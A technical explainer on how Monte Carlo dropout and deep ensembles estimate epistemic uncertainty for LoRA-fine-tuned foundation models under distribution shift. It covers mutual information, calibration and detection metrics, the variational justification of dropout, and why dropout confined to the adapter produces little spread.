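# Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles as uncertainty estimates for fine-tuned foundation models under distribution shift

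## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to know that it does not know?

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles are two methods for estimating how far to trust a neural network's prediction. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this when the network is in use, and runs the same input through many times. A deep ensemble runs the input through several networks trained from different random seeds. Both methods produce a set of predictions instead of one, and disagreement within the set counts as a sign that the network lacks the knowledge to answer. Practitioners now apply both to foundation models, large models that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to particular tasks. The methods are less well suited to these models than to networks trained from scratch, because adapted copies of one foundation model have nearly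 everything in common.

A fine-tuned model figuratively "knows that it does not know" to the extent that some number computed from its outputs goes up on inputs where its answers are unreliable. Someone can then set a threshold on that number and send the cases above it to a person.

### Fine-tuning and the LoRA adapter

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set, such as a few thousand exam questions with their answers. The pre-trained network is called the backbone. Adjusting all of its billions of weights takes a lot of computation, so practitioners often freeze the backbone and train a small addition to it, usually low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

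A layer of the network multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds a second path beside it:

h = W₀x + sBAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and s is a fixed scaling factor. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them to d numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, W₀ holds about 16.8 million weights, while A and B together hold 65,536. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, put rank-8 adapters on two of the matrices in each attention layer of Mistral-7b, which has 7 billion parameters. That left them 3.4 million parameters to train, about 0.05 per cent of the total.

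A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so BA is zero and h equals W₀x. Fine-tuning therefore begins at the pre-trained function, whatever the values in A. Two copies with different seeds give identical answers before the first training step, so any later disagreement between them must arise during fine-tuning.

### Near shift and far shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was fine-tuned on and the data it receives in use. An input from the new distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD). Shift ranges from mild to severe with no sharp boundary, but it helps to distinguish the two extremes.

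Near shift keeps the task and format but changes the subject matter. Balabanov and Linander tuned an ensemble on CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, and then gave it science and social-science questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. In far shift, the input hardly belongs to the task, such as a string of random characters in place of a question. Some shifts range from near to far. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) added random noise to radiology images in steps for *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark of uncertainty methods for LoRA-tuned models. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 1, which an observer would barely notice, to 128 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

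Far shift is the easier problem, since a crude filter could reject random characters before they reached the model. A physics question is harder to filter out because it looks, on the surface, like the questions in the tuning set.

For a fine-tuned foundation model, "out-of-distribution" (OOD) means outside the fine-tuning data, but unlike a network trained from scratch, the model may have already learned the new material in pre-training. Samplawski and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning improves accuracy on several datasets. Accuracy rose only from 0.912 to 0.918 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but from 0.387 to 0.842 on a task of evaluating logic circuits. They therefore consider it a poor test of OOD behaviour to tune a model on one set of general-knowledge questions and test it on another, as earlier work did. A model can give a good answer to an input unlike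 its fine-tuning data, and an estimate of missing knowledge should stay low for such an input.

### Ignorance and noise

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. Balabanov and Linander illustrate the difference with unfinished sentences. "The color of the sky is" has several reasonable continuations, and more text won't make one of them the right one. "Large language models are" is easy to finish, but a model whose training text predates the idea lacks the knowledge to finish it reliably.

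The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than these examples suggest. Balabanov and Linander also count uncertainty about the square root of 123456789 as aleatoric, because the architecture may be unable to compute it however long it is trained. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defines epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data or a more expressive model could reduce, and by that definition the uncertainty about the square root is epistemic.

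Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty also depends on which data is collected. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample in which a hidden fair coin fixes the answer to question B, and the training data contain only answers to question A, which are unrelated coin flips. A model can collect any number of answers to A and learn nothing about B, although a single answer to B would settle it. The uncertainty about B is a lack of knowledge, yet no amount of the available kind of data reduces it. Fine-tuning under near shift comes close to this situation, since another ten thousand commonsense questions may teach a model very little physics. Young therefore separates uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. An estimator that reports a single epistemic number does not distinguish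 the two, so its user cannot tell which data to collect.

### Measuring disagreement

The usual way to separate the two parts uses entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. For a yes/no question, entropy is 1 bit when each answer has a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero as either answer becomes certain.

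Take M members, which may be separately tuned copies or repeated dropout passes, and let p̄ be the average of their predictions. The entropy of that average, the predictive entropy, is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies stands for the aleatoric part. Mutual information is what remains:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

The mutual information I equals the average amount by which uncertainty about the answer would fall if we learned which member to believe. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this quantity is fundamentally Bayesian because it requires the model's parameters to be random. Fine-tuning produces one fixed set of weights, so the randomness has to come from somewhere else, such as dropout masks or repeated tuning runs.

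Here is the calculation for five members on a yes/no question, where each number is a member's probability of "yes":

| Members | Total uncertainty (bits) | Average member entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average prediction, 0.5, and so the same total uncertainty, 1 bit, but they differ in how much of that total comes from disagreement among the members. In the row where the members contradict one another, disagreement accounts for 0.57 bits, and this is the part that both methods are used to measure.

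If all five members give "yes" a probability of 0.95, total uncertainty is low and there is no disagreement, whether or not "yes" is correct. A good model should behave this way when the answer is "yes", but when it is "no", every member is confidently wrong and neither measure reveals the error. Examining the disagreement more carefully doesn't help, because mutual information can't exceed total uncertainty, which is already small. Balabanov and Linander saw signs of this failure when they trained their commonsense ensemble past its best point. Predictive entropy on the social-science questions fell, and they concluded that the ensemble had learned features that produced confident wrong answers. This failure, which fine-tuning causes under some conditions, is the central difficulty with both methods.

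In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) show that the calculation leaves out a bias term. They start with a risk that is large when a model puts probability on outcomes that are unlikely in reality, and split its expected value into the average member entropy, the mutual information, and the bias. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another) from the members' average to the true distribution. If all five members give "yes" a probability of 0.95, the bias is zero when the true chance of "yes" is 0.95 and about 3.8 bits when it is 0.05. The other two terms are the same in both cases because they depend only on the members' outputs. Computing the bias requires the true distribution, which nobody has when the model is in use.

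When every member of an ensemble predicts 0.5, the answer may be truly random, or the members may share a hedge. Young trained eight small networks on a noisy version of the hidden-coin problem, in which the answer to question B matches the coin 90 per cent of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty about B is 0.368 nats throughout, but the networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 nats to 0.00035 by the end of training, because log loss rewards a hedged 0.5 and every network learned to predict it. Young's theorem assumes training that drives every member to the single best predictor. Fine-tuning runs on one small dataset meet that condition only loosely, so the experiment doesn't establish how far their disagreement would fall, but training can still produce agreement between the members.

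### The dispute over mutual information

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. Among the properties they list for a measure of epistemic uncertainty is that it should be highest when the learner knows nothing. For a yes/no question, they represent knowing nothing as belief spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1. Of the 1 bit of total uncertainty in this state, mutual information counts only 0.28 as epistemic, leaving 0.72 as aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the belief is on "certainly yes" and half on "certainly no", although the learner has then ruled out every probability in between.

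They also object to the aleatoric term, because it averages over the beliefs of a learner that may be badly informed. In their image classification experiments, estimated aleatoric uncertainty started high with small training sets and fell as the sets grew in three of four cases, although the noise in the images had not changed.

Kirsch defends mutual information because it estimates how much further data would reduce the uncertainty of a prediction. It has long been used in active learning to choose which examples to label next. This defence assumes that training treats new data in an approximately Bayesian way, which Kirsch regards as established for many methods. Alamri and colleagues reject the approach of listing desirable properties and instead derive the measure from a chosen loss function. Log loss yields mutual information, and squared error yields the variance of the members' probabilities,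 which is the measure in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) offers another measure, which compares each member with every other member instead of with the average, though Alamri and colleagues note that it can become infinite.

Wimmer and colleagues seem to be right that a low disagreement score is weak evidence of knowledge, and anyone who reads 0.28 bits as "mostly noise" has been misled. But the dispute is about how to score members that differ. All these measures are zero when the members are identical, so switching measures would not reveal the error when five members all assign 0.95 probability to the same wrong answer.

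### Calibration and detection

Studies of fine-tuned models judge uncertainty estimates mainly by three numbers, and they do not all test the same ability.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. If a bin holds 100 answers, all given at a confidence of 0.95, and 80 are right, the bin's gap is 0.15.

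Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. On a yes/no question, an answer given with 0.95 confidence has an NLL of 0.05 if it is right and 3.0 if it is wrong, so a few confident errors can dominate the average. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, Samplawski and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA tuning moved accuracy only from 0.502 to 0.513 while NLL rose from 1.75 to 4.76. The tuned model was right about as often as before but far more confident when it was wrong, and the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the correct answer fell from about 17 per cent to under 1 per cent.

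The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a score such as predictive entropy or mutual information is higher for a random positive case than for a random negative one. In OOD detection, the positive cases are the OOD inputs. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

A model can be well calibrated and still fail to detect unfamiliar questions. If it answers everything with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 per cent right on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, its ECE is zero but its AUROC for telling them apart is 0.5. A model can also detect unfamiliar questions perfectly and be badly calibrated. If its confidence is 0.99 on every familiar question and 0.98 on every unfamiliar one, its AUROC is 1, even if only 60 per cent of its answers are correct. The networks in Young's experiment are a less artificial example of good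 calibration without detection. Over many tosses of the hidden coin, the answer to question B is "yes" half the time, so their prediction of 0.5 passes every calibration check, but their disagreement does not reflect the information they lack.

Good calibration on familiar data is also easy to achieve. Temperature scaling fits one number on held-out examples and uses it to raise or lower the confidence of all of a tuned model's predictions. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Samplawski and colleagues found that this was competitive with two much more complex Bayesian methods across a range of model sizes. A low ECE on the tuning task is therefore little evidence that a method will detect unfamiliar input.

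AUROC depends on which cases the evaluator counts as positive. Balabanov and Linander tuned one of their ensembles on MMLU's science questions and tested whether its uncertainty was higher on the other datasets. The AUROC was below 0.5 for both entropy and mutual information, which is worse than chance at OOD detection. The ensemble was generally less certain about new science questions than about questions from the other datasets. They explain that science questions are harder for this model, and that it retained its knowledge of the other subjects from pre-training. If so, the ensemble was rightly less certain about the questions it was more likely to get wrong. It might have scored well if the evaluator had counted wrong answers, rather than questions from the other datasets, as the positive cases.

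## How does dropout at inference produce an uncertainty estimate?

Calculating mutual information requires a set of predictions to compare, and Monte Carlo dropout produces that set from a single trained network. Dropout was first used to reduce overfitting. During training, random masks set some of the network's units (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) to zero, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed applying the masks after training too, and treating the resulting variation in predictions as uncertainty.

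### The algorithm

1. Train the network with dropout at rate p. Each unit in the chosen layers drops to zero with probability p, and the layer multiplies the surviving units by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected input to the next layer the same.
2. After training, leave the masks on and run the same input through the network T times, with a fresh random mask each time.
3. Average the T sets of probabilities. The average is the prediction.
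4. Compute the spread. For classification, the T passes take the place of the M members in the formula for mutual information. For regression, the spread is the variance of the T outputs, and a constant for the noise in the data brings it up to the total uncertainty.

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the average. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) used five passes to mark multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. The passes are independent, so they can run in parallel.

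Gal and Ghahramani trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before its last layer. They then rotated an image of the digit 1 in twelve steps and ran 100 passes at each step. The predicted digit changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. On the images classified as 5, the probability of that answer varied widely between passes. A single pass could have given a high probability without showing this variation. Gal and Ghahramani suggest that a system should ask a person to label such an image.

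### The variational argument

The algorithm would work mechanically whatever the spread meant. Gal and Ghahramani's main contribution was an argument that the spread approximates Bayesian uncertainty.

A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the network's weights ω, updates it on the training data to get a posterior, and averages predictions over that posterior. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network. Variational inference replaces it with the closest member of some simpler family of distributions, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Gal and Ghahramani chose the family in which each weight matrix has the form

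W = M · diag(z), where each zⱼ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise

(Their own formulas use p for the probability of keeping a unit. Here it is always the probability of dropping one.) M is an ordinary matrix of numbers, and training has to find it. To draw a sample from this family, one sets random columns of M to zero, which has the same effect as dropping the units that feed those columns. Writing q for a member of the family, the closest one to the posterior is the one that minimises

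−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ prior)

The first term measures how badly the network fits the training answers Y given the inputs X, averaged over all possible masks. Dropout training draws one random mask per example, which gives an unbiased estimate of this term. The second term penalises distance from the prior. For a Gaussian prior, Gal and Ghahramani approximate it by a sum of squared weights, which is the usual weight-decay penalty. Training with dropout and weight decay therefore minimises this objective. The resulting network approximates a deep Gaussian process, a stack of distributions over functions. An ordinary Gaussian process's predictions become less certain as inputs move away from the data, so one might hope for the same from dropout.

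Several assumptions support this result. The derivation puts dropout before every weight layer. It also ties the strength of weight decay, λ, to the other settings by

λ = (1 − p)l² / (2Nτ)

where N is the number of training examples, l describes the prior, and 1/τ is the variance of the noise in the data. A practitioner who picks λ for accuracy has implicitly made a claim about the noise. The bigger assumption is the family itself. Every column of weights is either wholly present or wholly absent, and there is no particular reason for the true posterior to look like that. The closest member of a badly chosen family may still be a long way off. And p is a free choice, since the argument goes through for any value of it.

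### What determines the spread in one layer

For a single linear output, the variance is easy to work out. Without dropout, the output is y = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where each product wᵢxᵢ is one input's contribution. With dropout, it becomes

ŷ = Σ wᵢxᵢ · mᵢ/(1 − p)

where mᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The expected value of mᵢ/(1 − p) is 1, so the mean of ŷ is still y. The variance of mᵢ is p(1 − p), and dividing mᵢ by (1 − p) divides its variance by (1 − p)², which leaves p/(1 − p). The masks are independent, so the variances add:

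Var(ŷ) = p/(1 − p) · Σ (wᵢxᵢ)²

Suppose four inputs contribute 3, −1, 2 and 0. The output is 4 and the sum of squares is 14. The standard deviation is about 1.25 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 3.7 at a rate of 0.5. Doubling every input would double both standard deviations. If a hundred inputs contribute 0.04 each instead, the output is still 4, but the standard deviation at a rate of 0.1 is only 0.13.

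The formula depends on the dropout rate and the sizes of the contributions, but not on how many training examples resembled the input. An unfamiliar input gets a larger spread only if it produces larger contributions, or contributions concentrated in fewer units. Gal and Ghahramani's plots are consistent with this. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them predict values beyond the end of the record. The spread kept increasing with distance from the data in networks with ReLU units, whose output can grow without limit, but stayed bounded in networks with tanh units, whose output levels off at 1 and −1.

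Training can still make the spread informative, because it changes the weights. For squared error, the average loss over masks on a training example with answer y* is

E(y* − ŷ)² = (y* − E ŷ)² + Var(ŷ)

Dropout training therefore penalises spread directly, but only on the training inputs. If training can find weights that reduce the spread on those inputs without changing it elsewhere, the spread will be lower on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. The formula doesn't guarantee this difference, and its size depends on the network and the task.

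Evidence is mixed on how well a network's weights compensate for an arbitrary dropout rate. Gal and Ghahramani's tanh networks began with less spread at a rate of 0.1 than at 0.2, but by the end of training the two were almost indistinguishable. In *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength* (2021), however, the measured uncertainty rose with the dropout rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) explain in *Concrete Dropout* that compensation is limited because, at a fixed dropout rate, a network can reduce its spread only by shrinking the weights it needs to fit the data.

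### The objection to a fixed rate

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as relevant data accumulate. But Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating the training set, even a thousand times, doesn't change the dropout distribution if the dropout rate and weight decay stay the same. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and real data rarely arrive as exact copies, but their worked example is more convincing.

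A linear network with d units has to estimate the mean of a random quantity. Osband and colleagues show that its dropout distribution has a standard deviation σ proportional to its mean μ:

σ = μ √(p / ((1 − p)d))

This is the one-layer variance formula with d equal contributions. With 100 units and a dropout rate of 0.1, a network that predicts 5 has a dropout standard deviation of about 0.17. If individual observations have a standard deviation of 1, the usual standard error of the mean is 0.5 after four observations and 0.01 after 10,000. The dropout standard deviation is 0.17 in both cases, so it is too small with four observations and far too large with 10,000. If the observations average zero, it is zero, even with only two of them. Adjusting the weight decay λ to the size of the dataset, as the variational argument requires, doesn't help, because the ratio of σ to μ doesn't depend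 on λ.

Osband and colleagues also trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on increasing amounts of data. Its dropout spread did not stabilize, while the spread of an ensemble trained on resampled data was much more reasonable. They were interested in agents that use uncertainty to decide what to try next. An agent that picks between two slot machines by sampling a dropout mask has the same chance of picking the worse one however long it plays.

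Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, drew a moderate conclusion from the same problem. They argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, so if the dropout rate was not tuned on that data, it is more plausible to view dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights. Without the claim to Bayesian inference, this reading also loses the theoretical reason to expect more spread on unfamiliar inputs. Wu and Williamson (2024), in *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation*, still present both readings as legitimate.

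An earlier complaint, in the appendix to *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), is compatible with this one, though it seems to point in the opposite direction. The appendix describes a dropout network fitted to twenty noisy points, whose spread fell to almost zero wherever there were data. The loss penalises spread at the training points, and a large network trained for long enough can find weights that fit each point under almost any mask. The linear network can't do this. The spread doesn't reflect how much evidence there is in either case, and the large network's spread can be close to zero in a region where it has only a few noisy observations.

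### Learning the rate

Gal and colleagues accept that the dropout rate has to fall towards zero as data accumulate, and Concrete Dropout achieves this by learning the rate p in each layer. When p can vary, the KL term includes the entropy of the mask, which is highest at p = 0.5. The objective divides this term by the number of training examples, so the entropy keeps p near 0.5 when there are few examples, and the fit to the data dominates and lowers p as the number grows. A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient with respect to p, so during training Concrete Dropout replaces it with a continuous mask whose values lie mostly near 0 or 1.

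Concrete Dropout tests learned dropout rates on a straight line, y = 2x + 8, with noise of standard deviation 1. The networks had three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the datasets grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned rates fell from about 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty fell as well. This is the right direction, but the fall in the rates is small. In a single layer, going from 0.5 to 0.2 only halves the standard deviation if the contributions stay the same, while a thousandfold increase in data should reduce a standard error by a factor of about 32. Any larger reduction has to come from the weights. Osband and colleagues note that the method has no guarantee about how quickly the spread converges or how close it is to exact Bayesian inference.

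Other work also treats the dropout rate as the weak point. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2020) cites earlier papers that tie the quality of the estimate to settings that need calibration. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes the method's poorer calibration, compared with ensembles, largely to its dependence on the rate. *Rate-In* (2024) adjusts the rate at inference by limiting how much information a layer may lose to dropout. On synthetic data, its intervals were narrower and more stable than those from a constant rate of 0.10, and the final rate didn't depend on the starting one. Narrower intervals on data like the training set are more efficient, but they don't show that the spread rises on unfamiliar inputs.

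### A direct test against Bayesian methods

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested whether the spread rises where data are missing. They generated points from a sine wave plus a random quadratic, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3, and left out those between −0.5 and 0.5. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2. They fitted three models to 15, 50 or 150 of the remaining points: a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled with a method that takes much more computation, and a dropout network with two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

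All three models fitted the curve better with more data. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network had narrow intervals near the data and wide ones in the gap and beyond the edges. The dropout network's intervals had roughly the same width everywhere, and were sometimes narrower where data were missing. More noise widened them by about the same amount everywhere. The pattern was the same in a two-dimensional version with the training points outside a central circle. The dropout network had 10,000 training points and the Gaussian process had 500. Inside the circle, the dropout network's errors were large, but its variance stayed constant.

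The dropout network's fit varied considerably with the seed. Over 100 seeds, its mean squared error averaged 0.384 with a standard deviation of 0.156. But the shape of the spread was consistent in the four runs that Djupskås and colleagues compared. When they pooled the predictions of networks trained from different seeds, the intervals widened in the gap much as the Bayesian ones did, and they resembled the Bayesian intervals even more closely when the networks were trained without dropout. The disagreement that widened the intervals came from separate training runs, and a single dropout network is trained only once.

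The one-layer formula may explain the flat intervals and why Gal and Ghahramani saw the spread grow on the carbon dioxide data. The spread increases with the size of the ReLU activations, which grow when inputs move far beyond the data but not when they move into a gap between data points. The gap here lies around zero, where the inputs are smallest. For a fine-tuned model, near shift is more like a gap than a distant extrapolation, because the format of the inputs stays the same.

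The study is limited because it used tiny networks on a regression task, and its main contrast rests on plotted intervals at one fixed dropout rate. Djupskås and colleagues say the method should not be rejected without further experiments. However, their result does refute the idea that leaving the masks on is enough to produce Gaussian-process behaviour, since the dropout network failed to show it on a problem simple enough to check by eye.

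### Where dropout goes in a transformer

Modern language models are transformers. Each of their blocks contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to a running vector for each token. The masks can go in three main places.

Dropout throughout the network acts on the attention weights and on each sublayer's output before the residual addition. This placement follows the variational argument most closely, but it needs T full passes through the model, which takes a lot of compute when the model has billions of weights.

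Applying dropout only before the last layer takes much less compute, because the backbone runs once and only the final layer runs T times. The survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) describes this as common practice, and Gal and Ghahramani used it for their digit classifier. The one-layer formula then gives the exact variance of the final scores without sampling. But the vector that reaches the last layer is the same in every pass, so the spread can't reflect any uncertainty about how the backbone computed it. If the backbone maps a physics question and a commonsense question to similar vectors, their spreads will be similar too. Most transformers also rescale this vector to a standard size, so an unfamiliar input can't raise the spread just by producing larger activations.

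With LoRA, dropout can also be applied to just the adapter's input. W₀ still receives the unmasked input, so the passes differ only in the adapter's small contribution.

Whether the backbone was trained with dropout also matters, because Gal and Ghahramani make their claim for networks that were. Google trained BERT, its 2018 language model, with a dropout rate of 0.1 in every layer, so BERT's weights have already adapted to the kind of masks applied at inference. Google pre-trained PaLM, a much larger model from 2022, without dropout. Large language models are typically trained on most of their text only once, so dropout has less overfitting to prevent.

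Turning on dropout at inference produces a spread of predictions even in a network trained without it, because the variance formula holds for any weights. But those weights don't minimise the variational objective, and training never reduced the spread on familiar inputs, so there is little reason to expect a smaller spread on them than on unfamiliar ones. Dropout also changes the average prediction. Suppose a ReLU unit, which outputs zero for any negative input, receives contributions of 2 and −3. Its input is −1 and its output is 0. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the contributions that are kept are doubled, so the four equally likely masks give inputs of 0, 4, −6 and −2. Their mean is still −1, but the outputs are 0, 4, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1. Such errors can compound over dozens of layers, and the resulting spread measures how sensitive the network is to dropped units, which may have little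 to do with what it has learned.

Fine-tuning with the dropout masks on lets the weights adapt to them but can reduce accuracy. Malinin and colleagues found that training with 50 per cent dropout severely reduced the performance of their convolutional network for brain scans. A frozen backbone can't adapt, so if the masks act throughout the model, the adapter has to compensate for the masks' effect on the backbone's billions of weights.

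## Why can dropout confined to the adapter say so little?

Adapter-only dropout applies random masks only inside the LoRA adapters, leaving the backbone intact. Practitioners often fine-tune with some adapter dropout anyway, in which case they only have to leave it on at inference. But repeated passes can differ only through the adapter's contribution, which is often a small part of the output.

### The variance of one adapter

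An adapted layer computes h = W₀x + sBAx. A reduces the input to r numbers, aᵢ·x, where aᵢ is row i of A. The adapter's output is the sum of r rank components, s(aᵢ·x)bᵢ, where bᵢ is column i of B. Dropout masks can act on the input x, on the r numbers aᵢ·x, or on the adapter's output.

PEFT, Hugging Face's widely used fine-tuning library, puts them on the input. Output k of the adapter is then

s Σⱼ (BA)ₖⱼ xⱼ · mⱼ/(1 − p)

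where (BA)ₖⱼ is the adapter's weight from input j to output k, and mⱼ is the mask on input j. This has the same form as the single linear output in the previous section, so its variance is p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared contributions. Adding up the variances of all the outputs gives

Var = s² · p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ xⱼ² · ‖column j of BA‖²

where ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in v.

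If the masks act on the r numbers in the middle, each rank component survives or disappears as a whole. Component i contributes s(aᵢ·x)bᵢ, and the total variance is

Var = s² · p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ (aᵢ·x)² · ‖bᵢ‖²

Masks on the output multiply each coordinate of sBAx separately, and the squares add up to ‖BAx‖². The three placements differ in how they treat an input for which Ax = 0, so that the adapter does nothing:

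| Masks act on | Variance divided by s²p/(1 − p) | When Ax = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter's input | Σⱼ xⱼ² ‖column j of BA‖² | Usually above zero |
| Rank components | Σᵢ (aᵢ·x)² ‖bᵢ‖² | Zero |
| Adapter's output | ‖BAx‖² | Zero |

Software libraries differ in where they place adapter dropout. The documentation for PyTorch's torchtune places it before the two low-rank matrices, "as in the original implementation", and the source code of MMPretrain does the same. Two NVIDIA libraries let the user choose, but by default, dropout comes after the adapter in *nemo_automodel.components._peft.lora* and before it in *bridge.peft.lora_layers*. Two people who both report an adapter dropout rate of 0.1 may therefore be measuring different quantities.

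### Where the variance disappears

All three formulas contain B, which starts at zero, so masking an untrained adapter (a "no-op" in Hugging Face's documentation page *LoRA*) changes nothing. The spread is therefore zero before the model has trained on any task examples, and it grows with the adapter. If B doubles and A stays the same, the standard deviation doubles. Bayesian uncertainty would start wide and narrow as examples came in. Training with dropout does reduce the spread on the fine-tuning inputs, but that spread never started wide. After light tuning, with few steps or a low learning rate, B is still small, and so is the spread on every input.

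The term W₀x has no dropout mask and adds nothing to the variance. All passes therefore share any error the backbone makes, as they do when dropout is applied only before the last layer.

Developers often merge a finished adapter into the backbone by replacing W₀ with W₀ + sBA, so that the tuned model runs as fast as the original. Merging removes the separate path that the dropout masks act on, so if dropout is off in the rest of the model, every pass gives the same output. This can also happen by accident, because the default dropout rate in PEFT is 0.0. A user who fine-tunes with that default and later switches dropout on for inference gets T identical predictions. Mutual information is then exactly zero on every input, which is the same score a fully certain model would get.

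### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question with a logit of 4.0, a score that the last step converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982 for "yes". The backbone supplies 3.5 of the logit and the adapter the other 0.5, split into eight rank components of 0.0625 each. Dropout masks each component with probability 0.1.

The squared components sum to 8 × 0.0625² = 0.031. Multiplying by p/(1 − p) = 0.111 gives a variance of 0.0035 and a standard deviation of about 0.06 in the logit. At this point on the curve, the probability changes by 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.018 per unit of logit, so its standard deviation is about 0.001. The mutual information is about 0.00004 bits, out of a total uncertainty of 0.13 bits.

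No dropout mask can change the answer in this example. Dropout removes all eight components at once in about one in a hundred million passes, and even then the logit is 3.5 and the probability of "yes" is 0.971.

With masks on the input, the spread depends on how the input contributions add up to the adapter's 0.5. If 4,096 inputs contribute equal amounts of the same sign, the standard deviation of the logit is only 0.003. If the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, it is typically about 0.17, because masking disturbs the cancellation. Even a standard deviation of 0.17 in the logit corresponds to only 0.003 in the probability.

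This calculation covers one layer that feeds directly into the logit. A real model may have adapters in dozens of layers, and a dropout mask in an early layer changes the inputs to all the later ones. The backbone's frozen weights add no randomness, but they can amplify or dampen the randomness that reaches them, so adding up the spread from each layer doesn't give the spread of the whole network.

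Experiments on whole networks suggest that adapter dropout often has little effect there too. *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, by Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), found that it barely improved on a single model. In image generation, *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) applied a high dropout rate at inference to adapters trained with little or no dropout, and the images kept their intended content. The paper attributes this to redundancy in the adapters. That redundancy helps with the paper's goal of combining several adapters in one image, but it also means that a dropout mask can remove much of an adapter without producing visible disagreement.

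### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The formulas give little reason to expect the spread to be reliably larger on unfamiliar inputs. If it were, even a small spread could be useful, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs.

With masks on the input, the variance depends on x only through the squares xⱼ², so it can be the same for an input that the adapter responds to strongly and one that it doesn't respond to at all. For example, an adapter of rank 1 with two inputs, a single output, A = (1, −1) and B = s = 1 responds strongly to (1, −1), for which Ax = 2, and not at all to (1, 1), for which Ax = 0. But the sum of squares is 2 in both cases, so at p = 0.1 both inputs get the same standard deviation, 0.47.

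The same applies to wide layers. Most transformers rescale their vectors to a standard size, so if the coordinates of x were all about equally large, the variance would be nearly the same for every input. Real activations are less even, so the variance does differ between inputs, but it depends on which coordinates are large and not directly on how unfamiliar the input is.

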